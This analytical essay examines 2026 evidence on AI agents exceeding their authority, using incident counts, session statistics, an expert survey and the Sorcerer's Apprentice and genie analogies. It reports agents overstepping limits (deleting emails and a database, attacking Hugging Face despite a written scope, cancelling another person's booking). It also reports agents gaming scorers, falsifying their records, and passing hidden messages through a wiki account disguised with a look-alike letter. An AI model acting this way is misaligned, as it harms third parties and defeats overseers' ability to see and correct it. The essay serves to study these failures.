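CLTR's collection comes closest to a count of overreach. Its researchers searched conversations with AI systems that people had posted on X between October 2025 and March 2026. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Systems Show Rising Tendency to Ignore Instructions, Study Finds* reports that credible incidents increased 4.9-fold over the period. CLTR calls these incidents "scheming", but its definition covers any system that acted against its user's intentions, even openly, such as an agent that deleted e-mails without permission and didn't hide it.

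The 4.9-fold increase in posts is large enough to take seriously, but many more people began using agents during those months. If use had grown by the same factor, the chance of trouble in any one session would have stayed the same. Users may also have become more eager to post such stories once earlier ones attracted attention.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a much shorter list, of 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. METR scores each case for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly exceeded its scope. In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent both overreached and was deceptive. This doesn't show that most overreaching agents are deceptive, because people are more likely to write about an agent that lies than about one that deletes a folder and admits it.

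### Why a share of reports is not a risk

The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = uses × chance of harm per use × chance that someone reports the harm

A database contains only the product. The risk from a source depends on the first two terms and on how bad the harm is, which the product leaves out. The figures below are invented to show how much this difference can matter over one year.

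| Source | Uses | Harmful events | Share reported | Reports | Total damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10,000 | 1,000 | 40% | 400 | $5 million |
| Error | 10 million | 4,000 | 5% | 200 | $4 million |
| Overreach | 1 million | 100 | 50% | 50 | $51 million |

Malicious use accounts for 62 per cent of the 650 reports, and overreach for only 8 per cent. Errors cause four times as many harmful events as malice, but they look rarer in the reports because victims of fraud often go to the police or the press, while an office that loses an afternoon to a muddled spreadsheet usually fixes it without reporting it.

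In this example, overreach does the most damage despite having the fewest reports. Of its 100 events, 99 cost $10,000 each and one costs $50 million. If that one event had happened the following year, overreach would have cost about $1 million and come last. Even several years of accurate records could give the wrong ranking if the worst events are rare.

Incident databases rarely record harm that someone prevented. At the company Gusto, about 10 per cent of Claude Code sessions since mid-May 2026 have included a command that Anthropic's classifier blocked. Some of those blocks were presumably false alarms, but the figure is a share of all sessions rather than a bare count.

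### Anthropic's flagged sessions

A company that runs an agent can count uses as well as harms. In August 2026, Anthropic compared Claude Code sessions in which users approved actions by hand with sessions in auto mode, where a classifier reviews the actions instead. An AI model graded the sessions on two scales from 0 to 10. The first measured severity, with 0 for overwriting a scratch file, 7 for deleting rows from a live database and 10 for leaking a company's entire source code. The second measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

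Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3 per cent contained an action graded 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested. In auto mode the figure was 2.4 per cent. Anthropic found a gap between the two modes at every severity level it tested.

These rates cover only sessions from May and June that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged for review, from accounts whose owners had agreed to share their data, so they are not rates for ordinary sessions. Anthropic does not give the number of flagged or unflagged sessions in either group, and without those numbers the comparison could mean very little. Suppose there were 100,000 manual sessions and 100,000 automatic ones, and serious harm occurred in 63 of each. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 automatic ones, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3 per cent (63 ÷ 1,000) and 2.4 per cent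 (63 ÷ 2,625). Auto mode would look more than twice as safe even though serious harm was equally common in both modes.

The users of the two modes may also have differed, since auto mode was not yet the default and people had to choose it. Programmers working on live databases might well have preferred to approve each step themselves, which would have made the manual sessions more dangerous from the start. But agents in auto mode tend to work longer without a break, which gives them more chances to do harm in a session, so the comparison may equally understate auto mode's benefit.

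A request can authorise actions by implication, so an action that nobody explicitly requested is not always overreach. In a manual session, the user may even have clicked "approve". The user may also have seen no prompt, because by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without one.

The result agrees with Anthropic's experiment, in which 1,053 testers missed most of the dangerous commands they saw. Auto mode probably prevents some serious harm that manual approval lets through, but the size of the benefit is unknown.

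### What 272 experts expect

There are no records to count for events that have never happened, such as an AI-assisted attack that kills a million people. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) instead surveyed 272 experts about AI risks, in three rounds in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then change their answers.

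The experts rated 24 risks from the MIT repository, each covering only those within their expertise. For each risk, they divided their probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the years 2025 to 2030. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, and then assuming "pragmatic" and cost-effective precautions.

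The table gives the five risks with the highest average severity, and adds AI systems that pursue their own goals.

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
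| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | Outside the top five | About 17% | 9% |

Malicious use ranks high on every measure. When the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, 26.8 per cent included weapons and cyberattacks, more than chose any other risk. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5 per cent.

The experts rated AI systems pursuing their own goals as less severe on average than false information but more likely to cause a catastrophe. They must therefore have put more of the remaining probability on milder outcomes than they did for false information, so they seem to think the harm could be either minor or disastrous.

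Lack of capability is in neither the top five for severity nor the top five concerns. The experts put its chance of causing a catastrophe at between 5 and 10 per cent if precautions are taken, which is low compared with the rest of the list but not in absolute terms.

The order of the leading risks is uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks runs from 15.1 to 27.5 per cent, which contains the estimates for four of the other five risks in the table. The absolute figures also depend heavily on the definition of catastrophe. Forecasting tournaments that used stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030. People who specialise in a risk may also think it worse than outsiders would.

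The list also doesn't match the four sources of harm very well. "Dangerous capabilities", the risk with the highest estimate, covers mass harm from malicious people, misaligned systems or plain failure, so the estimate doesn't separate these sources. Competitive dynamics and the concentration of power are structural risks, which don't fit neatly under any one source.

Saeri and colleagues also asked who should deal with each risk. The experts assigned high responsibility for nearly all the risks to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They rated users and the affected public as the most vulnerable, but no more than moderately responsible. The experts agreed especially strongly that developers are highly responsible for addressing malicious use, even though someone else intends the harm. Knowing the source of a harm is therefore not enough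 to decide who should prevent it.

### Where records and judgement part

Malicious use is a leading source of harm in both the expert surveys and the incident databases, but the kinds of misuse differ. The experts' most common concern is cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, which account for six of the 283 malicious incidents in the AI Incident Database's classified set. Of the rest, 193 are fraud, scams or targeted manipulation, and 84 are disinformation, surveillance or influence campaigns.

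There is a similar gap between incident counts and expert estimates for AI systems with goals of their own. The classified set has 261 incidents under system safety, 253 of them for lack of capability. At most eight of all 988 incidents, fewer than one in a hundred, can therefore involve an AI system pursuing its own goals. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from this risk within five years at about 17 per cent.

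Most of this disagreement arises because the databases count past harms of any size, while the experts were estimating the chance of enormous future ones. The six recorded cyberattacks don't rule out a later one that shuts down a power grid. A bank deciding how to protect its customers this year should give more weight to the 193 cases of fraud than to the experts' estimates. A government planning for disasters has little choice but to rely on judgement.

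Incident counts and expert surveys both provide weak evidence about overreach. None of the 24 risks in the expert survey is simply an agent exceeding its permission, and people classifying incidents can easily record such a case as a lack of capability. A developer could get better evidence by sampling sessions at random, including those its safety systems never flagged, and having people check what each user had authorised. It would need to publish the number of sessions sampled as well as the number of harms.

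## How well the Sorcerer's Apprentice describes present AI agents

Incident counts and surveys provide little information about overreach, so writers often explain it with a story. In the summer of 2026, several chose the enchanted broom. The story affects which remedies seem sensible, because someone who pictures a broom will look for a way to switch it off rather than a way to defeat it, as they would with a rebel. The records of that year's incidents are detailed enough to check which parts of the broom story fit.

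### The broom in 2026

Samuel Hammond, who writes for the Foundation for American Innovation, wrote in August that Goethe's poem "captures the current state of AI alignment", meaning the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. He pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot had all reported agents breaking out of containment. The foundation's essay dwells on the apprentice's panicked commands, which the broom ignores. In the attack on Hugging Face, however, nobody at OpenAI ordered the agents to stop, because the people in charge didn't know about the attack.

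In Fast Company's *With AI, we're all the sorcerer's apprentice*, Harry McCracken draws a closer comparison, to the moment when Disney's Mickey has watched the broom long enough to see that it works and takes a nap. McCracken admits to doing much the same. He watched every move when Claude filed his expenses, but he now starts coding agents shortly before bedtime and checks on them in the morning. He suggests that if OpenAI had paid closer attention, its model might not have broken into Hugging Face.

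The evidence mostly supports the comparison, except that Mickey sleeps while the broom floods the room, and OpenAI's staff noticed some of what their agents were doing. They found agents misusing the software store, repaired it and restarted the tests.

McCracken also suggests that AI systems that look devilishly clever may be "too crude to know better", like faceless brooms. That could describe the Claude models that mistook real companies for practice targets, but not the agents that wrote down that Hugging Face was out of scope and attacked it anyway.

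Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025) uses genies and film computers to argue that obedience may be more dangerous than rebellion. HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, kills its crew by following the logic of its mission, whereas Skynet in the *Terminator* films turns on people to preserve itself. Its real-world examples include the trading algorithms of the 2010 flash crash and YouTube's recommendations, which promoted controversy because it kept people watching.

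These are fair examples of systems that did harm by pursuing the targets people gave them, but those systems had little besides a target. The agents of 2026 also had limits, and some could reach their goal only by breaking those limits. "Obedience" doesn't describe breaking limits to reach a goal well, since the agents obeyed only part of their instructions.

### The genie coefficient

Schneier and Raghavan, in *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”*, propose a measurement based on the old stories. The genie coefficient would measure the gap between what a user meant by a request and what the AI system did. Its name is a pun on the Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality. They describe how to build tests for it but don't give a formula.

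Their argument starts from the fact that nobody can state a wish completely. If you ask a friend for coffee, he won't bring you a bag of raw beans or take a stranger's cup, though you never ruled out either. He works out what you meant from what he knows about people and coffee, or he asks.

They distinguish two kinds of genie:

- A Dionysus genie, named after the god who granted King Midas his golden touch, reads the request literally and delivers something the user never wanted. When the user complains about spam calls, it changes his phone number.
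- A golem genie, named after the clay guardian of Prague, delivers the right thing and tramples whatever is in the way. When the user wants a concert ticket, it poses as millions of buyers and crowds out everyone else in the queue.

One botched task can involve both. Schneier and Raghavan count the sorcerer's broom as a golem genie, and the disk-space agent belongs with it because the technician got the space he wanted. The agent that confused two folders is not a genie, since they exclude plain failures such as fetching the wrong quarter's figures. They also exclude prompt injection, where an outsider tricks the agent. In the revenge case, the agent did exactly what the employee meant, so there would be no gap between intent and action to measure. The coefficient therefore covers overreach and literal-minded misreading, but not malice or ordinary incompetence, which need other tests.

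Schneier and Raghavan propose testing agents against the "reasonable person" standard used in courts. Human judges would decide whether an agent's conduct fit such a person's understanding of the request. The tests would offer tempting shortcuts and include some tasks that no one can complete honestly. Testers would run the same model in different harnesses, the ordinary software that gives a model its tools and controls its access, to find out which limits hold.

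Schneier and Raghavan would weight each failure by the harm it could do. Suppose two agents attempt 100 tasks each. One makes ten bad choices that cost $20 apiece, and the other makes one that costs $50,000. The second agent does 250 times as much damage, even though it fails a tenth as often. Testers would also have to record how much work each agent finished, because otherwise an agent that refused every request would get a perfect score.

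Clive Robinson, a reader who commented on the essay, saw a danger in giving agents real tools and impossible tasks. OpenAI had done this with ExploitGym, and the containment had failed. His objection is more to the containment than to the test itself, but the better such a test is at tempting agents, the more damage a gap in the containment can do.

EHO Musings' *The Genie Problem* (2026), a newsletter article, raises a more basic objection. One of Schneier and Raghavan's examples is an Anthropic model looking for the cause of a stray scroll bar. It opened browsers, wrote its own screenshot tool and set up a local web server, none of which its user had requested. The article blames "unobserved authority", because somebody gave the agent those powers and then didn't watch it. It argues that the agent should find the cause, propose the smallest reasonable fix and wait for approval, and that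 a useful benchmark would count how often an agent significantly extended its own authority without asking.

That would be easier to score than a gap in meaning, and it matches the definition of overreach more closely. But the writer concedes that it is difficult to separate harmless local decisions from ones that need approval, and doing so requires a judgement about what is reasonable. Approval is also a weak safeguard by itself. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment let a dangerous command through, and GPT-6 Astra sometimes took an automatic reply as permission, though the newsletter's measure would give it credit for asking.

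Schneier and Raghavan hope that the standard will also help courts. A user would be responsible for the plain intent of his request, and anything that went against its reasonable meaning would be "the AI's misbehavior". Another reader, Chris Heinz, replied that a builder who knowingly uses unreliable steel isn't excused because he never meant the bridge to fall. His comparison exposes a gap in the proposal, because an AI system can't pay damages. If the user is not to blame, a court still has to decide who is liable among the people who built, sold and deployed the agent.

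### Agents that broke explicit instructions

The most obvious objection to the fable is that the broom obeys. McCracken quotes Steve Stone of the security company SentinelOne, who argued that the model in the Hugging Face attack "did what it was supposed to do". But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks, and the company has called the breach a failure of alignment as much as of security. The test's instructions allowed one route to the flag, and the agents took others.

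Goethe's broom disobeys instructions, as AI agents sometimes do. The apprentice tells it in ordinary words to stop, but it keeps carrying water because only the spell has any force. An agent may likewise give its task more weight than the restrictions that come with it. *Losing the Agent Game*, Conway's post on a company blog, describes an agent that ignored the safety instructions of an alignment director at Meta and began deleting her emails in bulk. Conway explains such cases without assuming malice. An agent pursuing an objective meets an obstacle, which is sometimes an instruction, and searches for a move that works.

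The reply works for persistence but not for concealment, because the broom in the poem never hides what it has done. Agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified parts of their own records. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) describes another case, in which OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki to exchange messages about their tasks. They made an account that seemed to belong to the wiki's administrator by replacing a Latin "e" in his username with a nearly identical Cyrillic letter.

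### Literal reading and faulty rewards

Another criticism is that language models, unlike a literal-minded genie, already understand much of what people mean. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026) says instead that AI cannot yet grasp the unstated context of a request. That claim is too strong. The agents that recognised Hugging Face as out of scope understood their instructions well enough to see what was excluded. Models do miss unstated dangers, as many did in OS-BLIND, but several of the worst actions of 2026 came from agents that understood everything relevant about what they were allowed to do.

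Raghavan and Schneier also claim that the AI completed its task in three cases: the deletion of PocketOS's database, the Hugging Face attack and the gym booking. Only the gym booking fits that claim well. According to *AI Alignment*, published by Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, the user asked the agent to move him up a waiting list, and it cancelled somebody else's reservation. He hadn't told it to do that, but the booking software allowed it. The Hugging Face agents never got a general cheat past the scorer they treated as a threat, and deleting PocketOS's database did not complete the routine job the agent was doing on the company's systems.

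If the agents understood their limits, the fault may lie in what training rewarded. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of Stanford lecture notes, uses the Midas story to explain reward misspecification, in which a developer specifies a goal inaccurately and the system optimises for the goal as specified. The reward corresponds to Midas's wish, and the training process to the literal granting of it. The resulting model may understand a user's request and still have learned to exceed its limits because training rewarded doing so.

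OpenAI's records contain examples of such lessons, including the agent that earned a reward by copying software it was supposed to recreate. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* considers it plausible that flawed training will select for misaligned motives, some much more dangerous than others. It tentatively proposes steering any such motive towards a harmless form of reward-seeking, much as a spillway carries floodwater safely past a dam. OpenAI's evidence about its own models is also not conclusive.

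Under this explanation, the fable still applies, but the apprentice is the developer, who casts the careless spell during training. The user receives a broom already under that spell. Careful wording can still help the user, as it should with the disk-space agent, but the user can't remove a habit the agent learned in training months earlier.

### "Rogue" and responsibility

Deven Desai, a professor of business law and ethics at the Georgia Institute of Technology, objects to the usual alternative to the fable, which is that AI agents go rogue. In Mapping Ignorance's *The 'WarGames' problem* (2026), he argues that only humans do that. Headlines that call AI agents rogue suggest that the agents were beyond their makers' control and that the companies could have done little. Desai names the problem after the 1983 film *WarGames*, in which a computer's game threatens to start a nuclear war.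 He argues that software with a fixed objective will pursue every available option, so developers who don't specify limits shouldn't be surprised when it does.

OpenAI's conduct supports him a good deal, because the company had received several warnings and had better safeguards available. The best reply, from CSIRO's article, is that rules against hacking outsiders or cancelling other people's bookings may help, but no one can predict every route a capable agent will find. An agent also has to recognise when a rule applies, and Anthropic's models attacked real companies after misidentifying their environment as a simulation.

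The ExploitGym agents had a written limit but went past it. Desai's argument is therefore strongest if "limits" means barriers that work whatever the agent decides, such as booking software that prevents one customer from cancelling another's place.

It is less certain whether the word "rogue" protects companies. Ahmed (2026), in *'Going rogue'*, argues that it is convenient for them because the public holds humans less responsible if it believes that agents act autonomously. He quotes Kate Crawford, who studies AI at the University of Southern California, on "accountability laundering", in which designer, deployer, business customer and user can each blame somebody else. He also cites the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who said that the agents in Anthropic's case were doing what people had told them to. Seth is roughly right about those tests, where the models had orders to attack, but his remark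 wouldn't apply to the Hugging Face attack.

None of these critics measures how the word affects readers, and there is at least one clear counter-example. In March, Fortune (2026) published a commentary warning of AI systems that could "go rogue and kill people", and its writer wanted prosecution of the people who build them to be "on the table". Krueger and his critics had a similar dispute earlier over "accident", a word that excuses developers for some audiences and not for others. Fortune ran Ahmed's complaint in August and, 19 days later, Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), so the complaint hasn't changed the headlines much.

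*The AI Pandora's Box is open* (2026), a column in South Africa's Sunday Times, mixes the pictures of the obedient machine and the rogue one by describing mops and buckets that "go rogue". This confuses a machine that won't stop serving with one that has stopped serving. "Unauthorised" is a better word than "obedient" or "rogue" for most of the 2026 cases, because it means that the agents crossed a limit without implying why.

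An essay in Social Europe reaches Desai's conclusion through a philosophical argument. It defines agency as the capacity to originate one's own goals, and tests for it by asking whether a system can refuse a task because of its own values or interests. The Hugging Face agents kept working on impossible tasks, whereas the essay argues that a real agent would have questioned the tasks or broken out in order to be free. It considers the agents sophisticated instruments and leaves responsibility with whoever sets their goals and operating conditions.

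The essayist acknowledges that some agents refused to join the attack, but he attributes this to statistical variation because the same models refused in some runs and joined in others. That is a reasonable guess, but it makes his test very hard for any AI system to pass. He counts compliance as evidence against agency and dismisses refusal as chance, even though people are inconsistent about their principles too.

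His conclusion that humans are responsible doesn't depend on the premise that AI systems have no goals. Employers often have to answer for what their employees do at work, even though employees plainly have goals. Relying on the premise is also risky, because a company could then try to escape blame by persuading a court that its AI system had goals.

### What an analogy can establish

The researcher Matthew Barnett objects more broadly to arguments from analogy in debates over AI. He argues that people pick the comparison that gives the impression they want and then treat it as evidence. Someone who compares AI to a baby chimpanzee, which may grow up to maul its keeper, could have chosen a golden retriever instead. Barnett accepts that an analogy can illustrate a possibility, but not that it makes the possibility likely. By the same reasoning, someone who compares AI agents to the apprentice's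 broom should explain why they didn't choose a toilet cistern, which also fills a container on its own but nearly always stops.

One defence of the fable is that predictions about systems nobody has built rest on intuition anyway, and an analogy at least lets others criticise the intuition. That was a fair defence in 1960, when Wiener had little else to go on, but it is weaker now that investigators can read what agents wrote before they acted.

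The fable also has no villain. *From the Sorcerer's Apprentice to Crystal Nights* (Ruffini and Castaldo, 2026) uses it only for what it calls proxy agents, which inherit their goals from a human operator and which people can shut down from outside. The paper contrasts these with agents whose goal is their own survival, as in Greg Egan's story "Crystal Nights", where a researcher breeds intelligent creatures by subjecting them to famine and extinction. The Hugging Face agents are mostly closer to proxy agents, since some of them ruined their own runs to help others, which agents seeking to survive would be unlikely to do.

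Even for proxy agents, Ruffini and Castaldo have to add a danger that the tale lacks, an attacker who gives the agent new goals through the text it reads. The omission matters because malicious use is a leading source of harm in the incident databases. A government that planned only for accidents like the apprentice's would have no plan for spies who use Claude Code or fraudsters who clone voices.

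### The story beside the Hugging Face attack

| Element | In the story | In the Hugging Face attack | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spell | One order with no quantity | Tasks with a definite end and a written limit, for agents that OpenAI had trained to persist | Partial |
| Missing word | The apprentice sees the flood but can't stop the broom | OpenAI could stop its agents but didn't know what they were doing | Poor |
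| Splitting | The hatchet turns one broom into two | OpenAI removed a message board, and the agents built another | Partial |
| Master | He returns and ends the flood with a command | The victim detected the attack and shut the agents out | Poor |

Of the three things the apprentice lacks, the missing stopping point best matches present agents, though Soares's cauldron is a closer match than Goethe's bathtub. ExploitGym had a clear finish, which was to produce the flag. METR found that agents had a cheat for every task within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it. They kept working because they weren't sure the cheat would count, much as the broom keeps fetching water for a cauldron that is already full. Agents with impossible tasks also had no point at which to give up. If OpenAI had accepted "I can't do this within the rules" as a finished answer, some of them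 might have stopped there.

The apprentice's lack of a working override is the misleading part of the comparison. He watches the damage and cannot stop it, whereas the usual problem in 2026 was that nobody was watching. AISI, for example, stopped its test soon after it learned of the unauthorised activity, but it took days to notice. A company that follows the story will install a stop button, which is worth having, but OpenAI needed somebody to realise that it was time to press one. A smaller lesson from the e-mail deletion at Meta is that typing an instruction to an agent is no substitute for a control outside it.

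The apprentice's attempt to stop the broom with a hatchet, which leaves him with two brooms, partly fits present AI agents. MINT Research's *AI Security and Loss of Control* (2026) recounts that OpenAI removed the message board when it rebuilt the software store, and that the models found another way to pass messages once testing resumed. Like the hatchet, the repair left the original order in force, but it didn't create any new agents. OpenAI launched the new agents separately and gave them the same impossible tasks, so withdrawing the tasks might have achieved more than removing the board.

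McCracken couldn't reconcile the master's return with the present, since neither the heads of AI companies nor governments seem likely to play that role. The end of the Hugging Face attack supports his view. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked for its credentials to be revoked and was told they already had been. The closest counterpart to the sorcerer was the victim's security staff, who didn't know whose agents they were fighting.

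In the story, the apprentice had to call for help because the broom couldn't, but the AI agents could have called for help themselves. In *Fragments* (2026), the programmer and writer Martin Fowler relays an exchange between the journalist Ezra Klein and the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, who were struck that none of the agents had told a human about the message board or asked whether it was allowed. Some agents had decided that they had no way to report the others, so a developer could give each agent a channel to a person who reads its messages, and reward the agent in training for using it.
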